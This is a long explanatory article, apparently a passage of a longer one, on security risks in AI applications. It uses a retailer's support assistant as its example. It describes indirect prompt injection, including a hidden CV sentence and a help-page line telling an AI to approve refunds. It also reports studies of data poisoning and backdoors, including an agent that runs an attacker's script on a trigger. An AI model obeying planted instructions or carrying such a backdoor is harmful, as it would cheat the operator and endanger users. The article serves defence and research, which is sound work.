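# Security risks specific to AI applications: training data, prompts, credentials and third-party models

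## What is in an AI application that is not in ordinary software?

AI application security is the branch of computer security that deals with programs built around a machine-learning model. Training adjusts a model's millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples well. The finished file of weights then does the work that hand-written rules do in other programs. Most companies that build AI applications today use a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one.

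An AI application has servers, databases and passwords like any other online service, and attackers target those too. It also depends on four things that are absent or less important in ordinary software: the data the model learned from, the prompts (plain-language instructions) that steer it, the credentials that control access and billing, and models made by someone else. An attacker might add false examples to the data, rewrite a prompt, steal a credential, or publish a model that contains something harmful. Specialists disagree about how much of this is new.

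### A support assistant and one customer's question

Suppose an online retailer runs a support assistant on its website. A customer types that her new kettle arrived cracked and asks whether she can get a refund without returning it.

The message first goes to a small model on the retailer's own server. The model is open-weight, which means others can download and run its weights, whatever its licence permits. The retailer got it from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish models and datasets. It then fine-tuned the model, training it further on several years of past support tickets so that it would sort new messages the way staff had sorted old ones. A short script that came with the download, called the chat template, puts the sorting instruction and the customer's message into the layout used in the model's training. The model returns the label "damaged goods".

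The application now looks for relevant help pages. Some weeks earlier, software turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The application turns the customer's question into an embedding too, compares the lists, and fetches the pages on breakages and returns. Fetching documents when a question arrives and adding them to what the model reads is called retrieval.

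A second, much larger model writes the reply. The retailer rents this model from an AI company and never holds its weights. The application assembles one long text for it, starting with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to be polite, discuss only orders and products, and pass any dispute about money to a member of staff. The help pages come next, then the conversation so far, then the question about the kettle. The application sends this text over the internet with an API key, a secret string that lets whoever holds it use the service at the owner's expense. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another. The AI company checks the key, runs the model and bills the retailer for every input and output token. A few seconds later, the customer receives a reply saying that a photograph of the crack is enough.

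The answer about cracked kettles came from weights that another company trained, a help page that the support team wrote, and a few sentences of English in the system prompt, not from a rule that someone at the retailer wrote. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers by what each can reach, and its classes apply here. A customer can type anything into the chat box. An outsider may be able to write on a page that retrieval later fetches. People who sent in complaints years ago supplied the fine-tuning data. A stranger published the downloaded model, and an employee can open the system prompt or read the logs. Several of these people need no access to the retailer's computers.

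### What ordinary software security takes for granted

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that earlier surveys of web security generally assume deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries. In practice, this amounts to four assumptions, and the support assistant violates each of them.

A person can read a conventional program to learn what it will do. If the retailer has a conventional refund calculator, a reviewer can find the line of code that sets the limit and work out the result for any order. The sorting model is a file of numbers, so a reviewer cannot find its rule for "damaged goods" or confirm that it has no unwanted rules. Tampered training examples can therefore change a model without leaving anything for a code review to catch. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, told the software security firm ReversingLabs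 that people can scan and approve a conventional program because its behaviour is fixed, while an AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as writing text) produces its behaviour afresh on every run.

Security testing also relies on the same input giving the same output. The refund calculator always returns the same sum for the same order, so a test that passes today keeps passing until someone changes the code. An LLM computes a probability for each possible next token, and applications commonly pick among the likely ones at random. After twenty good answers to the kettle question, the retailer can therefore conclude only that bad ones are fairly rare. Switching off the randomness helps, but the retailer can't control changes to a rented model. Nguyen, Le and Babar, whose study of developers' security reports is discussed below, excluded commercial models from one of their comparisons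 because the provider might update them without notice.

AI applications are also harder to repair than ordinary software. When a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, every copy of the program that takes the update loses the fault. If the assistant starts promising refunds it should not, there is no faulty line to correct. The retailer can reword the system prompt, filter the replies, retrain the small model on more examples, or complain to the AI company and wait. Each of these changes how likely a bad answer is, and any of them may make the assistant get answers wrong that it used to get right.

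The remaining assumption, that a computer can keep instructions apart from data, does the most damage when it fails.

### Prompt injection, and why the old cure does not carry over

Most websites keep their records in databases and query them in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build the query for an order by inserting whatever the customer typed directly into the command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of an order number then gets the database to execute it, and can sometimes read or alter everything the database holds. This attack is called SQL injection, and the way to prevent it is well understood. In a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with an empty slot, and the database works out what the command does before the customer's text goes into the slot. The database then treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains, so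 the programmer doesn't have to guess what an attacker might write.

Prompt injection looks like the same trick. A model reads text from an untrusted source and follows it as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never touches the recruiter's system, but leaves text where the system will pick it up.

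The retailer's assistant is open to it too. Suppose the help pages include answers posted by customers, and one contains a sentence telling any AI reader that the shop has approved all refunds. When the customer asks about her kettle, retrieval fetches that page, and the rented model receives the sentence in the same text as the system prompt. The customer has done nothing wrong and may notice nothing odd except a surprisingly generous reply. If the assistant can only talk, the retailer has to deal with an embarrassing promise. If it can issue refunds, the retailer loses money. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. They also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. An attacker may use an injection to jailbreak a model,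 but may also use one to steal data or misuse a tool.

LLMs have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which makes a database engine handle commands and values separately. As David C puts it, an LLM has neither data nor instructions inside it, only the next token to predict from the text so far. Chat templates place markers between the system prompt and the user's message, and training teaches models to give more weight to text under the system marker. But the markers are text in the same stream, and the extra weight is a learned tendency with exceptions. Some templates lack proper markers. Developers on Hugging Face complained that the template for one Nvidia model separated the speakers with everyday words that any user could type.

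The NCSC came to this view gradually, having suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known list of LLM risks, told ReversingLabs that its contributors had started with the same comparison and wrongly expected care to prevent most cases. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fully repair an LLM, and that an organisation that cannot accept the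 remaining risk may have picked the wrong technology for the job.

He thinks partial defences help. Marking outside text clearly makes an attack harder, and so does training models to rank instructions above anything that merely looks like one. He sees little value in filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording a request. His main advice is to limit what the system around the model allows it to do. When an LLM processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's post should be able to do only what the stranger could do. Logs also matter, because an attacker usually needs several attempts and the failed ones leave traces.

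David C hedges his claim that no full cure will come ("may never", "a good chance"), and it rests on how present models work. A model that took instructions and data through separate channels would weaken the argument considerably. The defences he describes are all attempts to separate the two within a single stream. He also recalls that SQL injection, an easier problem with a complete remedy, took about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare. People described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010.

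### The 2026 ranking, and where votes and incidents disagreed

Wilson's list is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), published on 3 August. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, and company auditors rely heavily on its lists. Earlier editions ranked risks by a vote among practitioners. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project chose this weighting so that one noisy year of data could move an entry but not rewrite the list.

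| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | How it might look at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A posted answer on a help page redirects the model |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply contains another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can issue refunds when it only needs to read orders |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The downloaded model is not what its page describes |
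| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampered tickets change how the small model sorts messages |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Someone runs up the token bill with long, costly requests |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant confidently gives the wrong returns deadline |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A customer gets the assistant to recite its system prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Retrieval returns a document the customer has no right to see |
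| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The website executes code contained in a reply |

Unbounded consumption rose furthest in the ranking. Its new description emphasizes that an attacker can use a crafted request or a stolen credential to trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Hidden context exposure broadens the 2025 list's "system prompt leakage" to include descriptions of the model's tools and any policy text the application adds out of the user's sight. OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover all of this hidden context, and therefore keeping secrets out of it. Improper output handling dropped five places even though its scope grew. Since December 2025, OWASP has had a separate list for the risks of agents that act largely on their own.

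Excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task requires, moved up the ranking because both the vote and the incidents pointed to it. Maccherone disagrees with its high rank. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs broad freedom to find and fix its own security gaps, and that restricting it will make organisations less secure. His argument makes sense for a system that repairs itself well, but the retailer's assistant doesn't do repairs, and preventing it from paying out money does little harm.

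Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes the project's explanation that teams defend hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, a firm that sells security testing, calls this the widest gap on the list. The project attributes it to practitioners still picturing a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window, when wrong answers increasingly feed straight into other programs that act on them.

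Both explanations are plausible, and the data don't show whether either is right. The project attributes a low count to good defences in one case and a high count to real danger in the other. Invicti goes further and treats the low count as evidence that the defences work, which doesn't follow. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The choice of databases probably affects the counts too. Vulnerability databases record flaws in products, so an injection against one company's private assistant may never get an entry, while a database of AI harms is where one would expect confident wrong answers to accumulate. The incident quarter of the ranking is best read as a record of what people report.

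The project's advice is close to David C.'s. It recommends that developers stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled, and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

### The case that it is still software

Many security engineers would accept most of this and still say that AI applications mainly fail in familiar ways. The best evidence for their view is *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), a study of the security problems that developers of AI projects raise among themselves. The researchers took the 687,653 models on Hugging Face that had at least one download and one "like" in January 2025, followed links from those models to code on GitHub, and collected about 2.2 million posts from the two sites. Only around 1% of the posts contained an explicit security keyword, so they labelled several hundred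 posts by hand and trained a classifier to find the rest, which gave them 312,868 security discussions. They then spent some 304 hours categorising a random sample of 753 posts, 368 from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub, by the problem each raised and any fix it offered. They identified 32 types of issue and 24 types of solution, grouped under four themes.

| Theme | Times an issue came up | Share of issues | Times a fix came up |
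|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 62% | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 22% | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 11% | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 5% | 6 |

More than four fifths of the issues concerned code, servers, outdated packages, loose permissions and the like, though a single post could count under several headings. One prominent complaint among them, with 85 mentions, was about file formats that can execute code when loaded, which is how a downloaded model file can carry malware. Even some attacks on models had ordinary fixes. Developers reported that someone could craft an image to deceive a model once software shrank it, and the proposed fix was to check the input parameters properly, as in any other program.

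The software share somewhat overstates the security problems. The largest group, with 325 mentions, covers crashes caused by incompatibilities between files, frameworks and machines, which many engineers would class as reliability problems. Without that group, software and external tools still make up about 80% of what remains, so the finding holds. The classifier's mistakes don't undermine it either, because the researchers found 116 false alarms while sampling and removed them.

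A bigger limitation is that the sources are public forums for open-source projects, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to closed models. A retailer whose API key has been stolen is unlikely to post about it on Hugging Face, and developers won't discuss a company's private system prompt on GitHub. Successful tampering with training data gives developers no symptom to report. Prompt injection is also scarce, and problems of model input and prompts make up 63 of the 1,525 mentions. OWASP's explanation for the low count fits open-source developers poorly, because most of them presumably have no large defensive effort under way. It seems more likely that injection shows up in finished applications, while these forums mostly discuss the components.

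Singh and colleagues supply a second argument, although they hold that LLMs reshape old web attacks. They compared the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws, and found at least one matching entry for every risk except misinformation. The matches for prompt injection include SQL injection, but also an entry that describes the LLM weakness itself, so some of the overlap exists because the catalogue was extended to cover LLMs. A matching entry also doesn't mean that the existing fix will work, since parameterised queries prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection.

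Treating an AI application as ordinary software works best for explaining how attackers get in. An LLM application usually calls other services and is called by them, as the AI tools company Respan (2026) notes, so the usual access checks and rate limits apply on both sides. In 2026, outsiders used a SQL injection flaw to reach the stored prompts of Lilli, the in-house assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. The software view explains repair less well. Nguyen and colleagues recorded 6 fixes for 77 data issues, and found that developers tend to treat the model as a black box and work around its faults from outside.

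For prompt injection, working around the model may be the right approach anyway. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, told ReversingLabs that what a fooled model is allowed to do is a question of permissions, which can be strict even when the model is unpredictable. The retailer could give its assistant a database login that can only read one customer's orders. Engineers were limiting logins this way long before LLMs, and the limit holds whether or not a stranger's post has fooled the model. It does not prevent a wrong returns deadline, because the model can give one without exceeding its permissions.

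## Where did the training data come from, and can anyone prove it?

Strict permissions can stop the retailer's assistant from paying out money, but they don't change what its models have learned. The small sorting model was trained on several years of support tickets. If it starts filing genuine complaints under "no action needed", the cause won't be visible in the code, and someone will have to go back through the tickets. That only works if the retailer kept good notes on them. Specialists call the origin of data its "provenance" and the recorded chain of changes since then its "lineage".

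### A record for the support tickets

Suppose the retailer exports its tickets in monthly batches and writes an entry for each. The figures here are invented, but a usable record needs these fields.

| Field | Entry for the March batch | What staff can look up later |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Support desk, 41,200 tickets, with ticket numbers | Which customers' messages are in the batch |
| Date | A named engineer exported it on 2 April 2025 | Which privacy notice applied at the time |
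| Licence or consent | Privacy notice, version 4, which covers improving the service | Whether the retailer may train on it |
| Hash | A short fingerprint of the exported file | Whether today's file is the same one |
| Filtering | A script removed card numbers and 900 duplicates; new hash | What dropped out, and when |
| Labelling | An outside firm sorted the remaining 40,300 tickets in May; new hash | Who decided that a ticket was "damaged goods" |
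| Use | Sorting model, versions 7 and 8 | Which models learned from the batch |

Filtering and labelling each produce a new file, which needs its own hash. The National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping such records in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. The agencies also want whoever changes a dataset to sign the new version, and they advise checking the ledger's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database.

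The customer with the cracked kettle asks the retailer to delete her data, as European privacy law often entitles her to do. Staff use her ticket number to trace her message to the March batch, its filtered and labelled copies, and two versions of the model. Erasing the message from the files is easy, but a ledger that nobody can erase is a bad place for personal data. The agencies say little about this problem except that old material may need deleting. The retailer can keep messages outside the ledger and record only ticket numbers and hashes of whole batches. Staff can then erase the message and add an entry saying so. The batch gets a new hash, and nobody can check the old one again because the original file is gone. The retailer still knows what data version 7 was trained on, but it can no longer reproduce that model exactly.

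Removing her ticket from the weights is harder, because version 7 was trained on it along with some 40,000 others and the weights file has no separate entry for it. The record shows that only two models are affected. The retailer can retrain them without her ticket now or leave it out of the next scheduled training, and its lawyers will have to say whether the second option is good enough.

In September an employee notices that several hundred complaints about one supplier's products in the same batch are labelled "no action needed". The retailer compares the labelled file's current hash with the one it recorded when the labelling firm delivered the file. If the hashes match, the bad labels were there on delivery, and the firm needs to explain them. If they don't, someone altered the file later on the retailer's own systems, and the checks before each training run will show whether that happened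 before or after versions 7 and 8 were trained on it. Version 6 never used the batch, so the retailer can return to that version while it retrains. Staff should also find out whether version 7 suggested labels for any later batches, because those would be suspect too.

The record can't settle whether several hundred bad labels were enough to change the model's behaviour, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

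### What a matching hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and with a modern function nobody can practically construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash of today's file matches the hash in the record, the file hasn't changed since someone made the record.

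A matching hash or valid signature shows only that data has not changed since its source published it, so it misses anything that someone did to the data before then. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) makes this point in its guidance on AI supply chains, which agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA, co-signed. It last updated the guidance in March 2026. For example, if a competitor files fifty false complaints through a retailer's ordinary web form, the retailer will hash them along with the real ones, and the hash will still match.

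A hash also needs to be stored where an attacker can't change it. Otherwise, the attacker can replace both the file and its hash, and the two will still match. Signatures make this harder because the attacker would also need the signer's private key, but a signature only shows who signed a file, and the signer may have been careless or lying.

The entry that links a dataset to a model is weaker still. Hashes can identify the exact dataset and weights, but they can't show that one produced the other, so the link rests on a statement by whoever ran the training. A sceptic could repeat the training at roughly the original cost, but would probably get slightly different weights, because training involves randomness and depends on hardware details.

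### Datasets that are lists of addresses

The retailer has its tickets, but many of the largest public datasets contain links to data rather than the data itself. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage curators from distributing the images, so each user has to download them from the listed addresses. The content at an address can change after the list is built, so a user may not get the image the curator saw.

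*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply someone could tamper with a dataset distributed as a list of image addresses and captions. Domain names are rented, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new images from the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list. The researchers calculated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year.

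"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested whether anyone still downloaded old datasets distributed as lists of image URLs. The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests and answered every one with "not found". Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of past attacks. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but could check only a sample of the domains with altered images.

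Their remedy was for curators to publish a hash of every image, so that users could discard any that no longer matched. Six of the datasets now have such hashes, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. However, of those 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites had presumably just resized or compressed most of the others. A user who discarded every mismatch would lose more than 60% of the surviving images to guard against a threat that nobody had yet seen in practice.

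That probably helps explain why the habit hasn't spread. Three large datasets released after the researchers' paper first came out had no hashes. *Theia* (2026), a July paper on training small image models, describes collecting pictures from Incidents1M, another dataset released as a list of addresses. The download program had to filter out error pages that appeared as image files, and it replaced each dead link with another from the 1.7 million still unused. These checks show that a download is complete, but not that it is the picture the curators labelled. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in models, still lists expired domains among the risks of web-scale training data.

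Wikipedia has a related problem even though it distributes its full text. Developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month, copying the articles in a predictable order. Someone who vandalises an article just before its turn can get the false text into the snapshot, where it stays even after an editor corrects the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could insert false text into 6.5% of English articles this way, and into a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They added that blocks on suspicious accounts would almost certainly prevent an attack on that scale. The security agencies repeat the 6.5% figure in their 2025 guidance without that qualification. The researchers proposed that Wikipedia randomise the order, or hold each snapshot back for a day so that editors' corrections can be included.

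Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to hash and no editors. Developers can instead choose to trust a fact or caption only if it appears on many unrelated sites, which makes an attack harder. The agencies recommend this, and advise organisations that can't do the necessary checking to avoid web-crawled data for now.

### Licences that got lost on the way

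A record should also show that the developer had permission to use the data, but records for public datasets often don't. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers commonly use for fine-tuning. Hugging Face showed no licence for 69% of them and GitHub showed none for 72% (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). By reading the original papers and repositories, the auditors reduced the share without a licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information had existed but was lost as people copied and repackaged the data. In 27% of cases, the label on Hugging Face allowed more than the creator had. The auditors thought this often happened because an uploader had copied the licence of some accompanying code.

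Later audits show little sign of improvement, although they cover different samples. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.5% of datasets labelled with permissive licences lacked the licence text. Such licences allow almost any use, provided that the licence text and copyright notice accompany the data. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), by the same team, traces 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Where a dataset's licence required people to share adaptations on the same terms, the requirement reached the application in 4.7% of chains.

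One of their examples is the kind of model the retailer might use to turn help pages into embeddings. It is labelled with a permissive licence, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Its publisher lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms that the label leaves out.

A dropped label doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. Jewitt and colleagues compared labels and did not examine contracts, and American courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted work needs permission. How a developer got its copy can matter more. The dataset Books3 held 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under a permissive software licence. In a lawsuit by authors against the AI company Anthropic, a federal court held that training on their books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion,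 and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. A company in that position would have benefited from recording where each file came from before training started.

Permission can also lapse. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the initiative, describes a rapid decline in the web data open to AI developers. This is one reason to record the date of collection along with the licence.

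### Labels, feedback, synthetic text and help pages

Developers and security teams tend to focus on large training sets, but the retailer takes in data by several smaller routes. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) urges organisations to "Know Your Supplier" for every kind of data an AI system uses, and urges policymakers to look beyond chatbot training data. Natanzi and Tang argue that the word "poisoning" is too coarse, because the same tampering has different effects in a training set, a store of documents or an agent's memory.

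The retailer never meets the people who produce the labels it buys. The Australian agency and its partners advise keeping any outside data on an isolated system until it has been automatically tested for malicious content and signs of poisoning. The retailer could also keep the written instructions it gave the labelling firm and have its own staff relabel a small random sample. This would catch widespread errors but could easily miss a few dozen targeted ones.

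Feedback is easier to overlook. If customers can click "helpful" or "not helpful" and the retailer later trains on the clicks, every customer can add to the training data. *AI Data Security* recommends holding such feedback to the same security standards as training data, with new testing each time it goes into a model. It also offers a rule of thumb that attacks tend to show up abruptly, while ordinary changes in what customers ask about tend to be gradual. But an attacker who adds a few false ratings a week would look like ordinary change.

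Synthetic text is text that another model wrote, perhaps to fill out a category with too few real tickets. The record should include that model's name and version, the date, the prompt and the terms of service. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its output to develop competing models, and Mahari and colleagues found that these terms accounted for 12.3% of all the licences they recorded. Lawyers dispute whether the ban binds somebody who downloads a dataset that another person generated. A retailer sorting its own complaints is unlikely to count as a competitor of OpenAI, but a company that sells the resulting model might. The Australian guidance favours real data because generated data can introduce biases of its own.

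Documents used for retrieval never enter the model's weights, so they are easier to fix than training data. A false help page affects answers only while the application can fetch it. Many retrieval systems keep a copy of the page and its embedding in the search index, so the page can still affect answers after it is deleted from the website. Removing it works immediately if staff remove those too. The record for each page therefore needs its author, the date of its last edit and the date it was last indexed. Natanzi and Tang suggest attaching such labels to the text itself, so that the application can refuse to fetch a stranger's post or give it less weight than a page by the support team.

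### What buyers can find out about someone else's model

The retailer can do all this for its own data, but almost none of it for the large model it rents or for the original training of the small model it downloaded. The 2025 guidance recognises this, and advises buyers to ask a model's developer for assurances about its data and sources, ideally a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a developer who never looked for any could sign it in good faith. The guidance also seeks evidence that a developer's filtering works, but concedes that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor" for which it can't yet prescribe methods. The Australian guidance asks organisations to obtain an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and other parts in a system, and to prefer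 models whose developers list their training sources. It describes fuller tracking of every change since a dataset's creation as still in development.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline". It begins with the developer, the model, the types of data and their overall size, and the Commission also asks for links to earlier versions. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. It may be useful to a publisher who suspects that a developer used its books, but it doesn't give the retailer a way to test whether anybody tampered with the data.

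Developers have reasons to disclose no more about their training data than they must. Mahari and colleagues cite the effort of documenting data at this scale and growing attention from copyright lawyers, and the Anthropic settlement won't have made developers more willing to list their sources. Even developers who publish their models' weights rarely declare the training data. Of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, only 7.1% had a declared training dataset, according to the July study by Jewitt and colleagues.

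Even US government agencies, which have far more buying power than a retailer, struggle to get information much simpler than an account of training data. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of twelve officials from six agencies about the software they buy. The officials wanted lists of the components in ordinary programs, but some vendors said they couldn't provide one, and others gave partial lists or mentioned open-source software without saying which. One official had got results by using the agency's size as leverage, but not every agency is that big, and there isn't always another vendor.

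## How much tampered data does it take to change a model?

The retailer's several hundred mislabelled complaints make up roughly 1% of a batch of 40,300 tickets. If somebody put them there on purpose, this is poisoning, which means placing tampered examples in data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Whether 1% is enough to change the model depends on what it learns about the same supplier from the other 99%.

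### How a backdoor gets in

Researchers have mostly studied poisoning that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker picks an unwanted response and a trigger, such as an odd phrase that nobody types by accident. They write documents in which the response always follows the trigger, and leave them where the developer will collect training data, perhaps on a web page or in a public dataset.

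The developer's filters remove spam, duplicates and text in the wrong language, but keep a poisoned document if it looks ordinary enough. Training then adjusts the weights, passage by passage, to make each actual next token more probable. Because the trigger phrase appears only in the attacker's documents, the model learns what should follow it from those documents alone. The developer's test questions don't contain the trigger, so the finished model's scores look normal. A tester would have to guess the phrase or find some sign of the backdoor in the weights.

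### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption from earlier experiments, that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. If this were true, large models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and 0.1% of it is an enormous amount. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models were trained on the standard 20 tokens of text per parameter. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double that amount.

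The researchers hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document began like a genuine one, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly broken text.

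The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. The table compares that fixed amount with what an attacker would need if the 0.1% assumption were right.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share held by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
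|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, the 250 tampered documents affected the smallest model later and less than the others. A likely reason is that clean text never mentions the trigger, so training on more of it does not make the model unlearn the link between the trigger and the behavior the attacker wants.

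The attack made models produce gibberish on command, which is much less harmful than stealing data. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour. It adds that attackers' main difficulty is getting any document into the training set, rather than producing enough of them. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

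### Harmful behaviour, and what later training removes

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful attack than making a model produce gibberish. They wanted an agent that works at a computer's command line to download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever it encountered the trigger. The attacker could then change the script at any time without altering the model again. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned up to 0.1% of those tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. They then trained each model further, without poisoned data, on examples of good answers, safety preferences and command-line tasks.

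The backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model survived further training, firing on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Its trigger was a type of file path that would occur naturally on the target's own machines, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything once the agent was in use. A different trigger, a rare string hidden in text that the agent read, worked on only 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned models scored 58.5% on general tests and the clean one scored 58.3%, a difference too small to alert anyone.

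Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent obeyed in any of 32 tries. They argue that a deployed agent meets the same situation many times, which is fair, but a 92.7% success rate on this measure could mean the agent obeyed in as few as 8% of single tries.

Cutting the poison to 2,500 documents left about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues had needed to produce gibberish reliably. With that amount, the agent took the harmful action in response to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. This result comes from a single training run. The researchers did not try the more effective file-path trigger at this level. Every model read the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text mattered.

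Bigger models were easier to poison. The file-path trigger succeeded on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but the evidence for that is weak because they tested only three sizes, all smaller than the largest model in the 2025 study.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with a different kind of poison. They planted short texts that praised one company over a rival, with no trigger, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When these texts made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model's preference for that company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary instruction training. The smallest model's preference rose by 18.6 points,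 and 7.4 remained.

The two teams used different poisoned data and different further training, so their results don't contradict each other. Later training can weaken an opinion about car makers because the subject comes up in ordinary text, but clean training never affects a hidden rule about one type of file path. It would be rash to assume that safety training removes the effects of bad data, or that it never does.

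### Fine-tuning data

An attacker needs far less access to tamper with fine-tuning data, because the datasets are small and often come from public repositories, labelling firms or, in the retailer's case, a complaints form.

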